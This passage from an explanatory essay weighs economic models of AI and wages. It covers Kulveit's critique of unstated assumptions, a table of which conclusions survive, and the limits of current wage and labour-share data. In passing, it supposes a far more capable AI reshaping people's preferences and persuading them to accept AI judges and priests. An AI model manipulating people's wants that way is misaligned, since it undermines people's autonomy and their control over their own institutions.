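Kulveit criticises assumptions that economists rarely state. Their models usually assume that only humans consume, but an AI with its own property and goals might spend money too. They treat people's preferences as stable, but a much more capable AI might change what people want as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. They also assume secure property rights, which depend on a government willing and able to enforce them.

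Kulveit illustrated the danger with ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6%. But this matters only if the forecast needs all of them. One commenter asked which conclusions fail, and suggested that predictions of very fast growth or a shrinking labour share would still hold if AIs were consumers and preferences could change. Kulveit replied that the central assumptions behind Acemoglu's estimate had roughly a one in a thousand chance of being true, and those behind one of Trammell's essays roughly one in a hundred. That is an opinion about how likely the assumptions are, and it doesn't show which conclusions depend on them.

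Going through the conclusions one at a time suggests that the commenter was largely right about growth and labour's share, but that Kulveit's points matter a great deal for human welfare:

| Conclusion | Effect of Kulveit's points |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero | Little changes, because human work is still a small part of the total whoever spends the rest |
| Output grows very fast | AI owners could reinvest more than humans would, or spend more, so growth could be faster or slower |
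| People become richer on average | This fails if AIs own most of the machines or if people lose their property |
| Jobs reserved for humans keep wages up | This fails if AI persuades people to accept AI judges and priests |

### What current data can show

Data on wages, labour's share of income and productivity can't yet distinguish between these models, partly because the models make many of the same predictions about the period before AGI. Rising wages today are consistent with both Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, in which wages rise forever, and the scenario in which wages collapse within 20 years.

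A fall in labour's share would not settle the matter either. That share was already falling in the United States in the early 2000s, long before language models, so AI can't be the only cause. Restrepo's limit on labour's share also doesn't mean much yet, because computers have far less capacity than human brains. By his figures, all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain can perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. At the pace of 1980 to 2007, when computing power grew a thousandfold, the computers would need another 35 to 62 years to catch up. Faster growth in computing or more efficient algorithms would shorten this.

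Average wages can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If one worker earns $10 an hour and another earns $30, the average is $20. If the $10 worker loses their job, the average rises to $30. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that average hourly pay jumped during the Covid pandemic for this reason.

Acemoglu's predicted productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years would be almost invisible in national figures. It amounts to about 0.07% a year, whereas American productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next.

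Data on single occupations could be more useful. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do everything in an occupation, pay follows the cost of the computing that could replace the workers. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, pay can rise while people still do some of the essential tasks. Researchers could test both predictions by tracking the pay of translators or copywriters as AI takes over more of their work. They would need to account for workers who switch to other jobs, because that option helps support wages now but would disappear if AGI could do those jobs too.
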